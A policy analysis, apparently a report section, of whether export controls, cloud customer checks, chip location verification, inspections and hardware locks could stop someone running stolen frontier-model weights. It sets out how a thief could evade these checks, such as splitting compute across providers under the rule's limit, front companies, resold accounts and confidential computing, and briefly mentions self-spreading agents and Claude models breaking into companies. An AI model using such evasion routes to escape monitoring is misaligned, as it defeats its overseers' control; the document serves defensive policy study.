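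Whether a thief can run a stolen model depends on how many chips it has, not on how far it trails the United States. A country that falls from a seventh of American compute to an eighteenth may still have more chips than before, and running the model takes a fixed number. Export controls can therefore widen the gap, which is the measure policymakers usually cite, and still provide no protection against some of the harms a stolen model could cause.

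Critics of the controls argue that they also push China to replace American chips with its own sooner. When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia chips, they buy from Huawei, which gains money and experience it would otherwise lack. If China eventually makes enough chips, the United States will no longer be able to deny it compute. CNAS's website cites a Reuters report that China has apparently built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which only ASML has sold so far. A prototype is a long way from mass production, but it weakens the assumption that China will continue to lack these machines.

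Beijing's reaction to the H200 offer suggests that selling China more American chips would not keep it from switching to domestic ones either. When the United States relaxed its rules, China discouraged its companies from buying, and CNAS thinks the resulting uncertainty helps Chinese producers such as Huawei grow. Lifting the controls now would not necessarily reverse China's move away from American chips, even if critics are right that years of American restrictions caused it.

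The controls may also make theft more attractive. A state with plenty of chips could train a comparable model itself, given enough time and skill. For a state short of chips, stealing the weights replaces a training run that it doesn't have the chips to do. The controls also reduce what the thief can do after the theft, so this added incentive doesn't make them a mistake, but stricter controls do increase the need to protect the weights.

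Smuggling weakens the case for controls but doesn't defeat it. If a third of China's compute is smuggled, the controls failed to stop those chips, but China might have bought several times as many without them. Better enforcement, such as checks on chips' locations, could also reduce smuggling. To address the risk, BIS has required licenses for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries since November 2026.

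A company that cannot import chips may still be able to rent them in another country over the internet. BIS did not extend its controls to large-scale remote use by Chinese companies until the same November 2026 rule.

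## Can cloud companies recognize a thief among their customers?

A cloud company that rents chips to a thief knows who opened the account, who pays and how many chips the account uses, but it normally does not know which model those chips are running. Customer verification, also called KYC ("know your customer"), can turn away someone who has no convincing identity, but it cannot distinguish a stolen model from a legitimate one. The United States has regulated large-scale chip rental since November 2026, but only for companies from certain countries and only above a limit within which a customer could still run hundreds or thousands of agents.

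### What the provider knows

| Information | What the provider can learn from it | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, company registration | Who opened the account | Who is using it |
| Card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet | Who pays | On whose behalf they pay |
| Number and type of chips | The largest model that would fit in their memory | Which model it is |
| Hours of use and how busy the chips are | Whether the work is steady or comes in bursts | What the work is for |
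| Network traffic | How much data moves, and between which addresses | The contents, if the customer encrypts them |

Some customers pay the cloud provider to install and run a model for them, so the provider knows which model it is. A thief would instead rent whole servers and control what ran on them, while the provider maintained the hardware and the network. Contracts usually forbid the provider's staff to inspect what customers run, and banks, hospitals and AI developers rent chips on that understanding.

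Moving the stolen weights onto the servers would not attract much attention. The 2,000 GB file from the earlier example takes about 27 minutes to upload over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The provider could see the large transfer, but companies often upload datasets of that size.

Running a model that somebody else developed is ordinary business too. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026) describes how American-owned data centers rent chips to inference providers, companies that run models for other people. At least 16 providers with headquarters outside China offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A new customer that uploads a huge model and runs it day and night therefore looks like many legitimate ones. The owner of the chips may also be two contracts away from the person typing the requests.

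Screening customers for suspicious patterns would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 of a provider's customers rent at least sixteen chips each, and one of them is running a stolen model. A program that flags 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would flag about 100 honest customers and, probably, the thief. A large provider could investigate that many customers, but to find the thief it would have to establish what each one was running, and identity documents wouldn't help with that.

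### An idea borrowed from banks

Banks have long had to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require something similar of companies that rent out compute. Providers would verify customers who rent more than a certain amount, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government.

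Egan and Heim argued that controls on rental could be more precise than controls on sales. A cloud provider can limit how much compute each customer gets and suspend access at any time, while a seller loses control of a chip after shipping it.

The scheme was meant mainly to show governments who was developing the most advanced models and to close a gap in export controls. Egan and Heim therefore wanted a threshold that was high enough to spare ordinary customers and that officials would adjust as technology changed. A thief who needs only sixteen chips would fall far below it.

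In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) proposed four roles for compute providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. They argued that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data, because information they mostly already have can indicate how much compute a job has used and whether it is training or inference. That would help find an unreported training run, but it would help less with a stolen model, because a large share of honest customers also run inference.

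### The 2024 proposal

The US government proposed its own version in January 2024, in a draft rule from BIS, the agency that runs the chip export controls. The rule would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and collect their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they logged in from. The companies would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

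The draft rested on two presidential orders. Trump issued the first in January 2021, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Biden issued the second, on AI, in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. BIS does not appear to have put the rest of the draft into force.

The abandoned part about training would not have applied to a thief who only ran the stolen model. The identity check would have been more useful because it had no minimum amount of compute, so even a foreigner renting two servers would have had to show who they were. But it covered only foreign customers, so a thief could have avoided it by passing as an American.

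### How the November 2026 rule works

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced American chips that they were barred from buying. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, calls cloud rental "a path of least resistance" for organizations that cannot buy the chips.

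The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation.

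The rule regulates the chips in the data center and leaves most of the old position on cloud services in place. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a company to get a license to export advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data center that will give certain customers "a significant volume of computing power". These customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

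Its other main provisions are:

- **The limit.** Significant means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips to which the customers have access.
- **Linked data centers.** As Morrison Foerster explain, several data centers count as one if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **Later changes.** A data center that bought its chips for other customers needs a license if it later starts to provide this much compute to the companies that the rule covers.
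- **Existing services.** Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".
- **An exemption.** The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.
- **Five more countries.** Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. As Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports, shipments to companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the companies file monthly reports.

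BIS decides on license applications for such data centers case by case. The rule also requires data centers and exporters to investigate their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries indirectly own or control them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies from these countries must identify their end users.

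A supplier cannot avoid liability under US export law simply by asking no questions. The law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and it treats deliberate ignorance as evidence of that awareness. But a supplier that investigates carefully and is still deceived by a convincing front company does not meet the law's standard for knowledge.

The exemption for recommender systems also assumes that the provider can find out what its customers are doing. A customer could claim to be running a recommender system while running something else. The provider would have only the customer's word and whatever it could infer from the pattern of use.

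### Chips inside the United States

The rule appears to leave out most chips in American data centers, because its requirement is triggered by an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. A server that a cloud company buys and installs in Ohio involves none of these, even if a customer in Shanghai uses it.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, could cover this case by giving the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote use of chips. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 to 22, but the Senate does not appear to have voted on it. BIS would have to write rules under the act before it led to any verification of customers. IST expects that carrying it out would require stricter customer checks.

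Two members of the House, one from each party, introduced a narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would allow cloud companies to voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies the legal clarity they need to do so, which suggests that some providers now hesitate to report their suspicions.

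### How many agents fit under the limit

An H100 or H200 chip has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer can use 757 of them without exceeding the limit:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The earlier speed formula shows how many agents that amount of compute could run, using the same hypothetical model stored at 8 bits.

1. Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by 8 bits gives 1.5 million trillion operations per second.
2. At 10% utilization, the chips achieve 150,000 trillion.
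3. Each token takes 200 billion operations, so the chips produce 750,000 tokens per second.
4. At 50 tokens per second each, that is enough for 15,000 agents.

If every agent has a context of 50,000 tokens, memory lowers the number as follows.

| Chip | Chips within the limit | Copies of the model | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (80 GB) | 757 | 23 | 800 to 7,400 |
| H200 (141 GB) | 757 | 47 | 700 to 6,900 |
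| B200 (about 180 GB) | 333 | 20 | 1,100 to 10,000 |

The low figures assume that the model stores its working memory as Llama-2-70B does, and the high ones assume Kimi K2.6's compact format. A model twice as large would at least halve the number of copies. All the figures assume that the thief uses the whole allowance to run agents and none for experiments.

Renting 757 H200s at $4.54 per chip per hour would cost about $82,000 a day, or $30 million a year. Most criminal groups would run out of money long before they reached the legal limit.

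The limit makes more sense for training. Even at their full theoretical speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4. The rule's text mentions the "training or running" of advanced models, so BIS also had inference in mind. But at this scale, the limit restricts companies that serve large numbers of users. Whether a customer needs a license depends on where it is headquartered and how much compute it gets, not on where its model came from.

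The provision on linked data centers also works better against training than against running a stolen model. In a large training run, the chips must constantly exchange results, which is much harder across data centers without a fast connection. Copies of a stolen model run separately, so a thief could rent 757 chips from each of ten unconnected providers and run ten times as many agents without any provider needing a license. But a workforce on 40,000 chips would take 53 such contracts, which somebody might notice.

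### Criminals, front companies, states and stolen accounts

Identity checks are probably most useful against a **criminal group**. The group has to pay about $1,700 a day for two servers, and doing that for months under a false name is harder than opening an account for a few dollars. A provider that insisted on a video call and a bank account in the customer's name would turn some groups away. But the November rule adds nothing in most cases. It does not cover a group in western Europe, and it covers a Russian group only if that group rents about 47 times as many chips as it needs.

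A group that cannot pass the checks could buy its own hardware. At the earlier assumed price of $500,000 each, two servers would cost about as much as 19 months of rent. A gang that earns millions from extortion could afford them, but it would also need power, cooling and someone to maintain them.

Verification works less well on a front company because its documents are genuine. It has a registration, a director who answers the telephone and a funded bank account. Its real owner may be behind several other companies, in a country that does not publish ownership records. The United States suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips to China. American officials began investigating in 2024 and have still not publicly established where all the chips went. A cloud company has fewer powers than those officials, and it loses business if it turns a customer away.

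The limit on compute does not restrict a front company that has hidden its Chinese owner, because the provider believes the company is from somewhere else. Such a company could openly rent thousands of chips, but an account that large would draw visits from sales staff and questions about credit. A state that wanted only a few dozen agents could avoid that attention by keeping its account small.

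A state with its own clouds does not need to pass foreign companies' customer checks. China's large cloud companies answer to Chinese law, and its government could order one to run a stolen model. Foreign checks matter to such a state mainly when it wants servers that nobody can trace to it, or more chips than it has at home. They might matter more to North Korea, which has money from stolen cryptocurrency but few chips. It would need a front company or a friendly government to get access to more.

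An agent that uses **stolen accounts** gets past verification because the real owners have already passed it. Such an account also has a payment history and perhaps permission to use hundreds of chips. A company that spends $5 million a month on cloud services might overlook the $52,000 a month it takes to rent sixteen H200s, which adds only 1% to its bill. An agent that took over a small company's account would probably lose it within days. Spending alerts and stronger logins help against stolen accounts, but extra identity checks at sign-up do not.

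### How Chinese customers buy access to Claude and ChatGPT

The trade in access to American AI models gives some idea of how well identity checks stop people who want to evade them. Anthropic and OpenAI do not allow the use of their models in China. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access anyway.

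The resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. They forward each customer's request through their own accounts, which are registered outside China. Anthropic or OpenAI therefore sees a foreign account holder and never checks the person in China who wrote the request.

Someone could resell access to chips in much the same way. A company in a permitted country would open an account, pass the checks and let somebody else log in to the servers. The cloud company would find this harder to detect than AI developers would, because developers run the models on their own servers and can scan every request for signs of resale, while a provider that rents out whole servers usually sees only encrypted traffic. If resellers can do business openly despite the developers' scanning, they can probably do so with rented servers too.

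The comparison has limits, though. Feldman's example shows that resellers exist and feel safe enough to advertise, but not what share of them the developers catch or how long an account lasts. A reseller who loses a cheap account can open another the same afternoon. Sixteen H200s cost $52,000 a month to rent, so a provider can afford to spend far more on checking each customer, and it has fewer such customers to check.

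### What the checks can still achieve

Supporters of customer verification can accept most of this and still argue that it raises a thief's costs, leaves records and lets a provider end an operation. The November rule has already affected large customers. Companies have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of data from the research company of that name. At $4.54 per chip per hour, that sum would rent about 316,000 H200s for a year. A state that hoped to run a large research program with a stolen model on foreign chips would have the same difficulty as these customers.

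But AIAIAI.FYI also reports that, according to SemiAnalysis, Chinese developers may respond by training models in China and running them abroad. Inference is easier to divide among small sites, so companies would probably adapt to a limit on large sites this way. A thief could run a stolen model at small sites abroad from the start.

For small operations, much depends on whether providers share what they know. Suppose each provider turns away 90% of the thieves who apply, and a thief applies to 20 providers. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one provider accepts is:

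1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If a thief can try 20 providers, a check that works nine times out of ten would usually let the thief through at one or more of them. Bresnick reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than half of the cloud market, but strict checks at those three alone would leave many smaller companies to try. If the first provider to refuse a thief could warn the other 19, the thief would need a new identity for every attempt. The Cloud Security Act would move toward such warnings, but reports to the Commerce Department would help other providers only if the department passed them on.

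A thief who has to keep changing identities runs a growing risk of exposure, even if every new identity works. Suppose providers close the thief's account every four weeks, and each new account has a 10% chance of exposing a real person behind it. Operating for a year would take 13 accounts, with about a 25% chance that none of them exposes anyone (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). A state whose officers are safe from arrest at home might accept that risk more readily than a criminal who could go to prison.

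Records are more useful once a developer knows of a theft. Investigators could then ask providers which accounts opened after the theft and rented enough memory to hold the model, which in the example is at least 2,000 GB. The list would still be long, but they could compare it with other evidence, such as the internet addresses that the intruders used. However, the developer may not discover the theft for years.

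Closing an account stops the copies of the model running on it and can end an attack in progress, which export controls cannot do. But the weights fit on a few ordinary hard drives, so a thief who has kept a copy can start again with sixteen free chips at another provider or through another stolen account. To close the right account, the provider must first identify which customer is running the stolen model.

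## Could data-center oversight find a stolen model that is already running?

A cloud company can check only its own customers. Data-center oversight would also cover chips that companies and governments own and use themselves. To stop a stolen model this way, regulators would have to know where the chips are, find out what they are running and be able to shut them down.

Data-center oversight could make a large operation running a stolen model harder to hide, but a small one would probably go unnoticed. Governments can already find most large data centers, but they can't reliably tell from outside which model a chip is running. The locks that could stop a chip remotely are mostly proposals.

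### Finding the data centers

A chip registry would work much like a car registry. The maker would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and later owners would report when they sold or moved it. Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make virtually all new chips.

Smuggled chips would be missing from the registry, and chips in military data centers might be too, since governments may not want to list them. An honest government would also have to convince its rivals that it had left nothing out. Barnett warns that states expecting a future ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips before it took effect.

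Officials can look for unregistered sites in other ways. Satellite images show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, electricity companies know who their large customers are, and shipping records may show where servers went. How well this works depends on the size of the site. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the three scales of use worked out earlier would need roughly this much power, before cooling:

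| H200 chips | Agents running at once | Power | Similar to | Share of the world's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 to 150 | 20 kW | Two or three electric cars charging at home | 0.00008% |
| 400 | 400 to 3,700 | 0.5 MW | A large supermarket | 0.002% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 to 370,000 | 50 MW | About 40,000 American homes | 0.2% |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

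A new site with 40,000 chips would be hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. But a state could use part of a data center that is already publicly known. In one as large as Colossus 2, 40,000 chips would be less than 3% of the computing power, and a satellite image would not show what they were doing.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification could show whether a chip has left the place where its buyer was supposed to keep it. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

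maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second. A chip whose reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server's request must therefore be within 1,000 kilometers of it. Detours and busy networks add to the delay, so the chip is usually much closer than that. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

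Estimates of the accuracy of location verification differ. TechSpot reports that Tim Fist, a former engineer, expects the method to identify the country a chip is in. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so a trusted server would have to be close by.

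Either would often be good enough for export controls, which mainly depend on the country a chip is in, but neither would find a stolen model. The method cannot reliably tell neighboring data centers apart or show who is using a chip. If a thief rented chips in Frankfurt, the method would detect nothing wrong, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be.

Nvidia already has a tool for locating its chips, Fleet Intelligence. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes it as optional software that customers install themselves. It estimates a chip's location from network delay and data about the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

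On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. NVIDIA also said it would keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery.

The tool covers over 100,000 chips, about 3% of the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of all Nvidia's AI chips. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A well-resourced adversary might still make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

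Smugglers have no reason to install the software. If a chip stopped reporting, Nvidia or BIS might know something was wrong, but they would still have to find the chip.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require this kind of check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and House members introduced a matching bill, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Transformer argues that BIS has too few resources to follow smuggled chips through a supply chain that spans many countries, so automatic checks could save it much of the work.

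The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main provision, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad within a year of enactment. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, as far as existing techniques permit, of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

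Signal delay is one of several permitted mechanisms. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists inspections and statements by the companies. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could satisfy the law with periodic audits alone.

Rehman objects that a data center's owner could prepare for periodic inspections, and argues for random or very short-notice visits like those used for nuclear sites. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is reasonable. It applies even more strongly to stolen models, because stopping a program takes far less time than moving a server.

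The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who used to design chips, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

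Nvidia's decision to require its own tool supports Foster's account, at least for the newest chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the company's new compliance program as a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls.

Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act as of early December 2026, but it may do so soon. In November, lawmakers were considering adding the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

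*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three bills to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, though the final text was not yet public.

The act would still leave large gaps. The committee's version covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, not those that stay in the United States. It also deals with where a chip is and does not require anyone to check what the chip runs.

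### Telling training from inference

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate for a moment, exchange results and start again together, often for weeks. Their power use rises and falls in step, and heavy traffic flows between the servers. When a company runs a finished model for customers, each group of servers works separately, requests and answers flow in and out all day, and demand falls while customers sleep. Inspectors could often tell training from inference with meters on the power supply and the network, without reading anyone's data.

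Modern training methods make training harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the run's time.

Monitoring technology is at an early stage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) listed how to monitor known compute among some 400 open research questions. A year later, Barnett wrote that monitoring mechanisms still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and would need to withstand attacks by states.

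Even a perfect classifier would only label a stolen model's work as inference, so it could not show that the model was stolen. It could be more useful against someone using a stolen model for AI research, because some experiments are training runs. But experiments can be small. The four Claude agents in the Athanor study used only 32 GPUs.

Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference once a dangerous model exists. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as weapons development or AI research, or they could verify that chips run only approved models.

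Looking for prohibited work usually means reading what goes into and comes out of the model. Even then, AI research looks much like other programming. Verifying that chips run approved models would avoid judging the content, and inspectors could do it by sampling:

1. The data center keeps a record of every request and answer.
2. Inspectors choose some of them at random.
3. They run the same requests through their own copy of the approved model.
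4. If the answers differ by more than small rounding errors can explain, some other model may have produced them.

If a share *p* of the answers came from another model and the inspectors checked *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the recorded answers came from a stolen model, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them about 99% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Making sure the record is complete is the difficult part. Inspectors would have to account for all the work the chips had done, because the stolen model's answers might otherwise be missing from the record.

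Ordinary provider logs would not be enough, because they typically leave out the requests and answers of a model the customer installed. In a privately owned data center, the owner also controls the logs. A state running a stolen model could withhold them.

### A privacy feature that also hides thieves

Many customers don't want anyone else to see what they run on rented chips, and confidential computing gives them a technical guarantee of that privacy. The hardware encrypts data in memory or blocks access to it, so even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. The chip also produces a signed report about the software and settings in use, which the customer can check before sending any data.

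Confidential computing helps to prevent theft. RAND's 2024 study of weight security recommended it because weights are otherwise exposed while a model runs. After a theft, it could also hide the thief's copy from the cloud provider's staff. Banning it would make honest developers' weights easier to steal, and a thief with privately owned servers could ignore the ban.

The signed reports could offer a compromise, because a chip could in principle prove that it was running an approved model without revealing the customer's data. The Decoder notes that Nvidia's location tool already uses the chips' confidential-computing features. But regulators would have to require such proof from every customer, including companies that develop their own models. Someone would also have to maintain the list of approved models and update it whenever a developer trained a new version.

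### Locks and licenses on the chips

A government could do much more if it could switch chips off. In one proposed design, offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid license, which runs out after a set amount of use. The owner then needs a new license, signed with a secret key that only the issuing authority has. If the authority refuses to issue one, the chip stops working.

A lock like this has a great advantage over inspections because nobody has to find the chip. A smuggled chip in a secret data center would stop when its license ran out. But if someone secretly ran a stolen model on a licensed chip, the chip would keep getting new licenses until the authority learned of the misuse.

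A chip with a 30-day license could keep running for up to 30 days after the authority decided to stop it. In the 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies, each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. If licenses were short enough to prevent such runs, a failure at the licensing authority could stop hospitals' and banks' computers within a day.

In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It adds a separate processor that checks how the AI chip is being used and can block work that breaks the rules. A secure enclosure protects the processor and the chip from tampering. The design is flexible because governments could agree on new rules later and install them as updates. A rule might limit the size of training runs or, if the checking technology became good enough, allow only approved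 models.

A chip that could itself block a stolen model from running would be the most direct defense, but it is also the furthest from use. Manufacturers would have to build the necessary processor and enclosure and put them on new chips, and others would have to be able to verify that they contained no hidden weaknesses. The design would then have to withstand attacks by a state that had the chip in its own laboratory and unlimited time.

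Barnett suggests a location-based lock that would let new chips work only if they securely prove where they are. The location check would always have to be on, because a check that the owner can disable cannot rule out that the chip is being used somewhere unauthorized.

Foreign buyers may refuse chips that another government can track or stop. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) recounts that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over what the regulator called "serious security issues" with the H20 chip. The regulator cited claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips could be shut down remotely. If American chips did have a remote shutdown feature, China would have another reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips no American authority could license.

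Even without this technology, states could switch off or disconnect chips and let inspectors from rival states check that they had done so. Barnett calls this a last resort because the owners would lose all the benefits of their chips, including those from harmless uses.

Stopping a self-spreading agent could require still more drastic measures. According to Barnett, a RAND report discussed destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, since some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

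### Why inference is harder to police

A developer needs thousands of closely connected chips for months to train a frontier model. Inspectors have time to find the site, and stopping the run early prevents the model from being completed. But a stolen model can start work within minutes of loading on a few chips. Each copy works independently, so stopping one does not stop the rest.

If inspectors had a 90% chance of finding any given site, they would stop 90% of training runs that depend on a single site. But if a thief ran copies of a stolen model at ten unconnected sites, inspectors would find all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), assuming that finding one site gives no clue to the others. Payment records or network addresses might lead investigators to more of the sites, but the thief could still have a copy of the weights elsewhere.

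Barnett concludes that a catastrophically dangerous model could "very likely" run on an unmonitored cluster. Barnett's definition of such a model includes one that can substantially help to develop a directly dangerous successor, so it covers AI research automation. The conclusion follows from the small size of frontier models. The proposed international regime would move all AI chips in clusters above a certain size into monitored data centers. A cluster far too small to train a frontier model, which may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, can still run one. The weights of the top open-weight models take up about 1 TB, which would fit on a single server with eight H200s:

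1,128 GB − 1,000 GB = 128 GB left for working memory

That is enough for between 7 and 73 agents, each with a context of 50,000 tokens. The low figure assumes the model stores its working memory as Llama-2-70B does, and the high figure assumes it uses Kimi K2.6's compact format.

Barnett writes for an institute that favors an international halt to frontier AI development, and "very likely" is a judgment, not a calculated probability. Closed models may also be larger than open ones, but a model ten times as large would still fit on nine servers, or 72 chips. The conclusion depends on how small a cluster governments are willing to monitor. If they monitored every server with eight H200s, a 1 TB model would have far fewer places to run.

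A limit on memory could work better than one on computing speed, since memory determines whether a model fits. Barnett suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters as a defense against training spread over many small sites. A 1 TB model takes up 500 GB when stored at half its normal precision, so keeping it off unmonitored clusters would require a limit below 500 GB, or fewer than four H200s. Many universities, hospitals and small companies would then have to accept monitoring.

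Finding a copy would not end the problem either. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Training leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints, so even a cooperative developer could not prove that none remained. If the weights were stolen, the thief might pass copies on before officials began monitoring.

### What full coverage would require

According to Barnett, relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI computing power. Oversight could therefore cover most of the world's compute fairly easily, but covering nearly all of it would be very hard. If large sites held 95% of the 20 million H100-equivalents, for example, the other 5% would be a million chips. If each had as much memory as an H200, they could run 62,500 copies of the 2,000 GB model in the earlier example.

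Governments would have to account for more than 99.8% of the world's compute to keep a thief from assembling 40,000 untracked chips, and for practically every server to keep the thief from assembling even 16 chips.

Most existing chips also lack the necessary features. At the end of 2025, the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s made up about 40% of the world's compute, assuming each equals 2.3 H100s, as the closely related B200 does. The remaining 60% or so, about 12 million H100-equivalents, was mostly older Nvidia chips and chips from other companies, and Nvidia's tool for signed location reports does not work on either. Even the newer chips lack the kind of lock that Petrie and colleagues propose.

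If every chip sold from the end of 2027 had a monitoring mechanism, and the world's compute tripled each year as American compute roughly has, the older chips' share of that compute would fall to a third after one year, a ninth after two and 4% after three. But nearly all of the older chips would still exist. Large cloud companies generally plan for servers to last five or six years, so chips sold just before the end of 2027 might run until 2032 or 2033, and longer if someone bought them used.

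Barnett proposes selling fewer chips to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead, which would keep new chips in large sites where they are easier to find and track. Someone would still have to work out which cloud customer was running a stolen model.

### Which governments would have to agree

Running a stolen model at large scale requires large, visible sites. A state that wanted hundreds of thousands of simulated researchers, with enough chips for their experiments, would have to build such sites or take over existing ones. Foreign intelligence agencies could notice the construction, the power use or other users suddenly losing access to chips. They would not know the model was stolen, but they would have a reason to investigate. Oversight is therefore more promising against a state trying to overtake a leading lab than against a criminal group with one server.

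International inspections could go further. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. The comparison is closest for large data centers, which inspectors can count and revisit. Missiles are also large and countable, but a file of weights is neither, and its owner can copy it between inspections.

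The United States and China would have to agree first, since they lead AI development and each could bring in its allies. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also matter because their companies make advanced chips, fast memory or the machines that produce them. Countries where companies are building data centers, such as Malaysia and the Gulf states, would matter too. Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

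If criminals stole a model, governments would mainly have to cooperate to search and close small sites. If a state stole it, the agreement would depend on that state's cooperation. For example, if China stole an American model, American inspectors would need access to Chinese data centers, including military ones, and China would expect the same access in return. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today but might if they came to believe the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

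## What weight security do AI companies attach to these capabilities?

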